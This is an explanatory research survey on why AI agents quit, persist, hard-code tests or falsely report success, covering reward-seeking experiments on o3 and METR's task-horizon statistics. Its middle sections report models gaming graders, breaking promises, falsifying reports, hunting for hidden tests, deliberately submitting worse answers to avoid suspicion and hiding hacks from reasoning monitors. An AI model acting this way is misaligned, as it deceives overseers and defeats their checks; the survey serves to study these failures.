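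They then changed the rewards to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Trying now earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so it beats refusing only if *p* is above 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, the new rewards alone had no useful effect, because the model refused too rarely to learn that refusing was better. Guan and colleagues therefore rewrote the endings of its failed attempts as refusals and added these to the training. The share of its failures that were wrong answers instead of refusals fell from 65.5% to 7%.

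The trained model also refused more Sudoku puzzles, which were not part of this training. Its refusal rate rose from 11% to 37%, while its success rate barely changed, from 46.9% to 46.3%. If it had made the extra refusals at random, its success rate would have fallen to about 33%. So it mostly refused puzzles that it would otherwise have got wrong, as an agent that follows the stopping rule should. But a simple rule could also produce this result. A Sudoku solution is easy to check, so the model might refuse whenever it has worked for a while without finding a solution that passes.

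For comparison, the team trained another version of Qwen3-8B to imitate a fixed set of correct answers and refusals. That version refused 95% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none. It seems to have learned to refuse almost anything unfamiliar, regardless of its chances of success.

Training can also make an agent persist too much. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents trained with the shortest horizon gave up too soon, while those trained with the longest kept working on tasks they had nearly solved. On one text-editing task, an agent with an 8K training horizon succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds of action. With a 16K horizon, it succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23 rounds. Persisting longer helped on tasks that required recovering from errors, but the agent also did it on other tasks. Eight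 attempts are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the overall pattern fits a general habit of continuing better than it fits a new estimate of the chance of success on each task.

### Abandoning an idea after one failure

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents carry out whole scientific projects, from proposing ideas to running experiments and writing papers. It reports that a model will often abandon an idea when the first experiment gives a negative result, and attributes this to a lack of drive. The paper offers the comparison of a cat, which will spend twenty days trying to open a locked food container, while a model that understands the lock gives up after one try. It gives no count of how often models abandon ideas this way.

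Another cause Sun and colleagues mention is that the models, unlike experienced researchers, don't know that first experiments usually fail, often because of a bug. Not knowing this could make a well-motivated agent quit.

Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being good, and that a bad idea always gives a negative first result. If good ideas also fail their first test 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance that the idea is good only slightly:

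0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%

An agent that believes good ideas fail their first test only 20% of the time will instead put the chance that the idea is good at 17% after a failure. If the reward and the resources needed per experiment are the same, it may be right to stop, given what it believes. These numbers are invented, but they show how a mistaken belief can look like a lack of drive. Telling the agent how often first experiments fail because of bugs could separate the two. This should help an agent with the wrong estimate but do little for one that doesn't care about the result.

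The same system also persisted when it should have changed course. Sun and colleagues describe agents that kept training with the same method and settings in every round until a person ordered them to explore alternatives. They attribute this to a lack of motivation, as they do quitting. An explanation that covers both quitting and carrying on is hard to test unless it specifies when each should happen. They also report helplessness, which could be a belief about control, as it is in the models of Huys and colleagues.

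*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tended to choose the tasks they had rated themselves as more motivated to do, and to put more effort into them and do them better. This suggests that an agent's low effort on a task need not be random. It is weaker evidence about what causes the differences in effort, because models learn from text in which people describe what they enjoy and work hard at. A learned association between a type of task and a level of effort would produce the same correlations.

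### Thinking less about harder puzzles

The best-known case of apparent giving up comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Researchers at Apple tested three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on several puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Past a certain difficulty they failed, and their reasoning became shorter, although it was well below the length limit. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on how these models reason.

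A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that the test did not distinguish solving a puzzle from writing out the solution. A tower of *N* discs takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 discs. Even at five tokens per move, the list would take over 160,000 tokens, more than the models could write in one answer. The reply reports that several models, when asked for a short program that prints the moves, wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens.

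Critics also objected that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. Each pair includes an agent, and the other person may not be with another pair's agent unless their own is present. If the boat holds only three people, six or more pairs can never get across. A model that gives up on such a puzzle is right, but the scoring counted it as a failure.

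*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which revisited both puzzles, offers another interpretation of the shorter reasoning, that the models had in some way detected that they could not finish the puzzle and so put less work into it. An agent following the stopping rule would do the same when its odds were poor. A model that gets each move right with a probability of 0.999 has about a 36% chance of writing out the 1,023 moves for ten discs without an error. For 15 discs its chance is practically zero, and more thinking beforehand would hardly change that.

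The stopping rule may also explain why models behave differently on Countdown puzzles, where trained versions of Qwen3-8B wrote responses three to four times as long for eight numbers as for four. The length of a Hanoi solution can be calculated at the start, so a model can predict early on that trying to write it out will fail. Countdown has no such early sign of failure, and a model can keep trying new combinations. A skill bundle could show the same difference if it had learned from texts whose writers describe the method for a long, repetitive solution without listing the steps, but keep searching when a sum doesn't work.

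The models succeeded when asked for a program, as the stopping rule predicts, because a program takes much less writing to answer the same puzzle. But programming textbooks often use the Tower of Hanoi as an example, so the models could have recalled the program without working anything out. A better test would use a puzzle with an equally long solution and a short program that the models had never seen.

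## What do shortcuts and false claims of completion show?

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a function that fails two of its twenty tests. The agent adds two lines that return the expected answers for the inputs in those two tests, runs the tests and reports success. All twenty tests now pass, but the function still gives wrong answers for similar inputs. Programmers call this hard-coding. It is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend.

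The same two lines could have any of three causes:

- The agent has a habit. Special cases for failing inputs often earned a reward in training, so it now writes them whenever a test fails, without working out the consequences.
- The agent wants a working function but is saving effort. It judges that a real repair would take too long and that the special cases cover most of what the programmer needs.
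- The agent is pursuing a high grade, and the tests decide the grade. It does not matter to the agent whether the function works on other inputs.

We would expect habits from a skill bundle, while the other two causes require something like a bounded optimizer. But an optimizer can have habits too, as when chess masters see a familiar checkmate and miss a shorter one.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, use two debugging agents to show that different strategies can get the same score. Agent A hard-codes the failing cases. Agent B works out what kind of bug would explain them and repairs the algorithm. The score *M* is 1 if all the provided tests pass and 0 if they don't, so *M*(A) = *M*(B) = 1. In their terms, the score does not identify the strategy, and an evaluator needs a second measurement that differs whenever the strategies do.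 They suggest measuring the size and structure of the agent's edits.

That would be enough to tell A from B, but not to explain why A hard-coded the cases, because any of the three causes could have led an agent to write the same two lines. To find the cause, an evaluator has to change the conditions and see whether the agent still hard-codes the cases.

### What each cause predicts

The stopping rule for how long to work can also be applied to how well to do the work. Suppose an agent's goal is a working function, which it values at 10 units of effort. An honest repair takes 3 units and always works. Hard-coding takes 1 unit and gives the programmer what they need 85% of the time. The repair is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 and hard-coding 8.5 − 1 = 7.5, so the agent hard-codes. If a better debugging tool reduces the effort of the repair to 2 units, the repair is worth 8 and the agent should choose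 it instead.

An agent that puts the same value on a passing grade would keep hard-coding. Both methods pass the tests, so the easier repair is worth 8 to this agent and hard-coding is worth 9. An agent with a fixed habit would also keep hard-coding, since it never compared the two methods.

| Change | Habit | Saving effort | Pursuing a grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that the grader rewards something else | No change until further training | Little change, unless the agent takes this as a hint about what the user wants | Does whatever it now expects to score well |
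| A check becomes more likely | No change, unless training taught it to react to signs of a check | Fewer shortcuts, if a failed check means redoing the work | Fewer shortcuts that the check would catch, and perhaps better-hidden ones |
| Honest work becomes cheaper | No change | Fewer shortcuts | Fewer shortcuts only once honest work costs no more for the same grade |

Of the three tests, changing what the grader rewards best distinguishes the causes, because only an agent pursuing the grade should reliably adjust its behavior to match. It is also the hardest to arrange, because the agent has to believe the change is real.

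### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to do this with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Companies train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually an automatic process) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

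The researchers trained the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that presented the grader's preferences as established facts. The documents never described an AI acting on these preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe them, or might recognize a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. One model they studied reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

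At first, the documents covered only one party's preferences, and this did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between them:

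gap = rate of single quotes when only the grader prefers them − rate of single quotes when only users prefer them

The gap is positive when the model follows the grader over users and negative when it follows users over the grader. A model with a fixed habit has a gap of zero, whichever marks it normally writes. For most results, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, which keeps differences comparable when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

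Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, after training each version to please a different party. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party every time. On three other sets of tasks, however, it rated the version trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader. They attribute this mainly to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. A bias in the method would also explain the result. Such a bias would be a problem for judging a single model, but less so for comparing stages of the same training run.

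The main experiment made such a comparison using versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at four stages of a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. The researchers made 36 copies of each version, covering six pairs of parties, three choices of coding style and both directions of preference, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gaps between other pairs changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The trend was strong on short Python tasks but weaker and mixed on some others.

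The researchers then gave the models a more serious choice. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and a leadership that demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
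|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

During training, the model's honesty came to depend more on the grader, but the late version was not simply less honest. The early version also broke its promise much more than 40% of the time before reading any documents, and both sets of documents made it more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty brought the subject to mind.

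### What the experiment can show about goals

A fixed habit of breaking promises doesn't fit the late version's results, because both copies would then have broken their promises about equally often. Saving effort doesn't fit either, because cheating was just as easy for both copies. A model that cut corners on behalf of OpenAI's leadership would also have cheated more when the leadership wanted the task finished, but the late version cheated less. Of the three causes, only pursuit of a grade predicted this result.

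The experiment can't show why the model pursued the grade. The model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both motives as reward-seeking, since either would lead a model to do what the grader rewards as long as a grader is present.

The experiment also doesn't rule out every kind of skill bundle, because "work out what gets scored and do that" could be a single learned rule. Following it takes more than a triggered response, since the model has to combine a new belief with the task in front of it, but choosing quotation marks doesn't require a long plan. The results are good evidence that the late version selected some actions by the score it expected. They are much weaker evidence that one general process governs everything the model does, and Højmark and colleagues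 limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

The effect may also be specific to certain models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this type of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, or something particular to OpenAI's training may have produced it in o3. This result doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model seek reward.

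### Why training might produce each cause

A habit can spread in training even if it isn't rewarded. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers gave some of a small simulated agent's actions an extra trait, but rewarded the agent only for the quality of its actions. The trait became more common when it tended to occur with good actions and rarer when it tended to occur with bad ones.

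False reports of success could spread in the same way. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 attempts at programming tasks. Sixty succeed, and 48 of those end with the sentence "All tests pass", as do 12 of the 40 that fail. The sentence appears in 60% of all attempts but in 80% of the successful ones. If training teaches the agent to imitate its successes, the sentence becomes more common, even though it played no part in the grading. To the extent that the agent treats successful and failed attempts alike, it will also write the sentence more often after failures.

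Other work suggests that long and varied training favours pursuit of the grade. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

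Varied training can favour working out what the grader wants over learning a separate trick for each environment. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 attempts in training, and every environment has its own trick for scoring well. The agent can practise each trick 10,000 times if there are 10 environments, but only 10 times if there are 10,000. It can practise working out what the grader wants in all 100,000 attempts either way. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same process, such reasoning could dominate after training even if it was very rare at the start, provided the training was varied enough.

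The prediction supports the view that heavily trained agents have some general process, because tricks tied to one environment lose out as training environments become more varied. It gives much less support to the view that this process involves goals. The rule "run the tests before submitting" also works in many environments, and an agent can follow it without thinking about its grade. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* allows for such rules. In that model, a pattern spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and a "motivation" can be as simple as closing every bracket one opens.

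The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because the later versions had more training rather than more varied training with the same computation. A proper test would require training some copies of a model on a few environments and others on many, with the same computation for each, and then applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to every copy.

### How often agents cheat

In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to tempt them, two saved versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of attempts. The models searched for the grading program or opened it in up to a third of samples. In one case, the user asked for an odd number, but hidden data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model dismissed the request and gave an even number.

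An explicit promise did not stop the late version of o3 from cheating either. It broke its promise about the editing tool in roughly 87% of attempts, even before reading any of the invented documents. This version had no safety training, so the figure does not estimate how often the o3 that customers used would have cheated.

More recent public models have cheated too. In an evaluation cited by Højmark and colleagues, METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests. Saving effort doesn't explain this well, because the agent did extra work to find out how it would be scored. A simple habit doesn't explain it well either, unless training offered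 many chances to extract hidden tests in this way.

Cheating can also spread beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. In one experiment, researchers trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to cheat on invented tasks where cheating did little harm. The rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When the researchers trained the models only on tasks without oversight, cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. A habit tied to particular tasks would not have spread this far, but a somewhat broader habit might have, because the tasks all had a similar structure.

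Højmark and colleagues examined the same question with two models that other researchers had trained to cheat. They note that a model could learn a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without learning to follow its grader's preferences in general. On one choice of coding style, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Learning to cheat therefore seems to make a model follow its grader's preferences more, but the size of the effect differed greatly between the two models.

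These rates become outdated quickly. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) cites a new report which found that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A lower rate does not show which cause of cheating has weakened. Developers could have trained away a habit, made the models more capable so that honest work is easier, or taught grade-seeking models that cheating now lowers their grade.

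### Error, habit or deception

An agent that falsely reports finished work may believe the report. It may also write the report out of habit, without consulting anything it knows about the work. Or it may deceive, which here means that it has information that the report is false and makes it anyway because of the report's effect on the reader.

A false claim of completion could be an honest mistake, a habit or deception, and changing the situation should help distinguish them. An honest mistake should become rarer if the agent sees the failed test results just before it writes its report. A habit should persist even then. Deception should depend on what the reader wants and can check.

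GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own pilot experiment could well have been an error, because the model may not have connected the missing answers with its token budget. The agents' premature claims to be finished in the runs that Zheng and colleagues studied are consistent with either an error or a habitual closing line. Nobody has reported rerunning these agents and showing them the evidence against their claims, so there is no good reason to call the claims lies.

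In the broken-promise cases, however, the late version of o3 made false statements much more often when it believed the grader would reward the result, as deception predicts. In one transcript, the model planned to promise never to use the tool and then use it, and wrote "This is explicit deception". Højmark and colleagues selected that transcript for its clarity, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A habit of claiming success would have led it to submit the perfect solution.

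### Why written reasoning is limited evidence of motive

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a frontier reasoning model often wrote out its intention to subvert a task before acting, and that another model, GPT-4o, was very effective at spotting reward hacking from this text. An explicit plan to cheat is useful evidence, especially when the model then carries it out, but it may not settle whether the model runs on learned heuristics or pursues goals with limited resources.

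The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence, because the text may leave out things that influenced the answer, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports. On the tests designed to tempt o3, its two versions wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So each version took such actions without mentioning the grader in at least 7% of its attempts.

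Training can widen this difference. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks in which the model did not mention what it was doing rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

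If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention it less often.

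This can happen without any intent to hide. The penalty makes certain words less likely, and a habit of hard-coding can continue without them. A model that pursues its grade might also stop writing the words because it has learned that they lower its grade. Both models would take the same shortcuts without mentioning them, so the omission is little evidence of motive. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

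## Do failure statistics over many attempts separate the two explanations?

A single failure is usually weak evidence about which explanation is right, but thousands of attempts might follow a pattern that only one explanation predicts. Researchers have studied two candidates. One is how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the other is how much its errors vary when it repeats a task.

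### Task length in human time

METR rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that typically take people two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone.

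*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to complete each task as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its success rate from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

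Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts a two-second question and a day of debugging on the same scale, and the scale stays the same when a new model comes out. An agent's own working time would be less useful because it depends on the hardware and on how the agent works. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go code that a person would build up gradually. The human times come from people METR hires who don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the code might need much less.

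In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of just under an hour. A year later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks of that length and had often guessed how long they would take humans. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

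METR published its newest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), after adding much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the original paper.

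These figures apply mainly to software tasks that a program can grade. Models did worse at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The horizon also depends on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated its cheating.

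### A half-life for agents

The horizon is one point on a curve, and the shape of the rest might contain information about why agents fail. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simple shape in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). It assumes a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, and Ord measures each stretch by the time a person would need for it. If *H* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

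*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*H*)

An agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by *H*. If *H* is one hour, the agent has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, 25% on a two-hour task and about 6% on a four-hour task.

Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 50% chance of completing Tuesday's has a 25% chance of completing both.

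The formula also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He judged that his curve fitted about as well as METR's with one adjustable number instead of two, but he did not test this formally.

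Ord took the constant hazard as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. This could support the view that agents lack a general goal-directed process, because a system that keeps comparing its progress with its goal should catch some of its own errors, whereas a chain of learned responses might continue without correcting them.

People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord put the constant-hazard prediction for 12-hour tasks at 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so his formula gives 0.4%, and people exceeded the prediction by more than he stated. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human curve might average the results of people with different abilities.

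### A hazard that falls

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(λ*t*)^κ)

λ sets the overall rate of failure and κ determines how the hazard changes with length. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard rises if κ is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the hazard by 2^(κ−1), so with a κ of 0.6 the hazard falls by 24% per doubling.

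Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, with values between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up his assumption of a constant hazard. He says the models' values cluster around 0.6, near the bottom of Hamilton's range. As models improved, λ fell, but κ hardly changed.

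The effect of κ is easiest to see if every agent has the same one-hour horizon. These success rates follow from the formula:

| Task length | κ = 1 (constant hazard) | κ = 0.6 (typical model) | κ = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A low κ helps on long tasks but hurts on short ones, so κ doesn't measure skill. It may seem to measure how well a system corrects itself. Hamilton cautiously suggested that people correct errors better than models do, and that just making models larger may not close the gap. Ord also thinks people and agents still differ in an important way.

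Ord has doubts about the data, however. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low κ produces this pattern, so he expected the model's κ to be close to the human value, but the estimate was similar to those for other models. Ord was puzzled and suspected that the data for any one model are too noisy. The Weibull curve also fits no better than the curve METR uses, and perhaps slightly worse. Yet their estimates of the task length at which a model would succeed 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

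Another problem with the comparison is that people and models could fail in different ways. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* notes that people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or reaching an eight-hour limit. Models had no time limit and failed only by submitting wrong answers. If people abandoned the same share of tasks at every length because they lacked the right expertise, their success would depend less on length. This would lower κ even if nobody corrected any errors.

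Errors in the human times matter too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the correction lengthened the human times for all tasks by the same factor, it would change λ but not κ. If it lengthened them more for long tasks than for short ones, κ would fall.

A larger reanalysis casts doubt on the Weibull curve itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. The hazard would then be close to zero in that range and higher on either side, but a Weibull hazard can only rise throughout, fall throughout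 or stay constant.

### Easy and hard tasks in one average

A more basic reason not to infer self-correction from κ is that nobody observed the hazard fall while an agent worked on a task. METR's analysis uses only whether each attempt succeeded, so the "hazard after five hours" comes from comparing five-hour tasks with slightly longer ones, and some of these tasks may be much harder per hour than others.

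Ord had warned about this in a footnote to his first essay. In an invented example, half the tasks of every length have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The overall success rate is the average of two curves,

*S*(*t*) = 0.5 × exp(−0.1*t*) + 0.5 × exp(−*t*)

and the overall hazard is the average of 0.1 and 1, weighted by how many attempts of each kind have not yet failed.

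| Hours | Overall hazard per hour | Share of surviving attempts that are on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1% |

The overall hazard falls by four fifths, although the agent never recovers from an error or becomes more reliable. Nearly all the attempts on hard tasks have failed by the fifth hour, so the average then reflects the easy tasks. Between one hour and five, success drops from 64% to 31%, and a Weibull curve through those two points has a κ of 0.60. A mix of easy and hard tasks can therefore produce the κ that Ord considers typical of models, even without self-correction.

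METR's tasks seem to differ this much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3% of them. The human curve combines results from different people as well as different tasks, which could lower its κ further.

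Measuring task length in human time can also lower κ. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing at each step, but a task that takes people twice as long requires only about 1.5 times as many steps from the agent. The number of steps then grows as *t*^0.6, and the success rate follows a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6. The hazard per human hour falls, even though the hazard per step is constant, because each additional hour adds fewer steps.

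Good recovery doesn't necessarily produce a low κ either. An agent that makes one serious error per hour and always has a 90% chance of repairing it has a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, so its κ is 1. Recovery makes an agent's hazard fall only if the agent gets better at recovering, or makes fewer errors, as the task goes on.

To separate recovery from mixing, researchers would need many attempts at the same task and a record of when each one went irreparably wrong. Suppose 100 attempts at a five-hour task have a constant hazard of 0.3 per hour. About 74 should still be on course after one hour, 55 after two and 41 after three. If about 74 were on course after one hour but clearly more than 41 after three, the hazard would have fallen during the task. Even then, the start of the task might be harder than the end. Building tasks from interchangeable parts in random order would solve that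 problem, but METR deliberately avoids tasks that split into independent pieces, and doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task.

Counting errors and repairs in the agents' transcripts would show more directly how often an agent recovers, whatever the shape of the curve. But an agent with a learned habit of running the tests after every edit would also repair many errors, so a high repair rate wouldn't separate the two explanations without further experiments.

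### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Repeated attempts at the same task allow a different comparison. An agent pursuing the wrong goal might fail in the same way each time, while an agent pursuing no goal might fail differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure which kind of failure is more common. They split a model's error into two parts:

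error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one. Variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

On a single pass-or-fail test, an agent that fails with probability *q* has an error of *q*, a bias² of *q*² and a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). An agent that fails 30% of the time has an error of 0.30, made up of 0.09 from bias and 0.21 from variance, so its incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 70%. An agent that always fails has an incoherence of 0. For several tests, incoherence is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors.

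Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, which were current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would object to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. They applied the split to each task's unit test results for the software repairs. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split that compares probabilities, and two alternative versions gave similar results.

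In every setting, the models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although they succeeded about as often.

Longer reasoning could accompany more inconsistent errors without causing them. A model that is unsure how to approach a problem may both write more and try something different each time. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Changing the budget is closer to an experiment than sorting attempts by length, so length is more likely to be a sign of inconsistent errors than their cause.

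Averaging several answers also helped. With o4-mini on the science questions, it reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged but didn't change the bias. However, an agent can't average irreversible actions, such as deleting a file, in this way.

The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, they learned where the algorithm was heading sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Bias and variance both fell, but bias fell faster, so incoherence rose.

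### The dispute over "incoherence"

According to the paper's abstract, AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. A critic on LessWrong objected that the experiments could not support this prediction and were reported selectively in the abstract. The critic wrote that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most comparisons.

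The critic also objected that, under this definition of incoherence, a nearly perfect model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. On the single pass-or-fail test, too, an agent that fails 1% of the time has an incoherence of 99%, and the figure falls as the agent fails more often.

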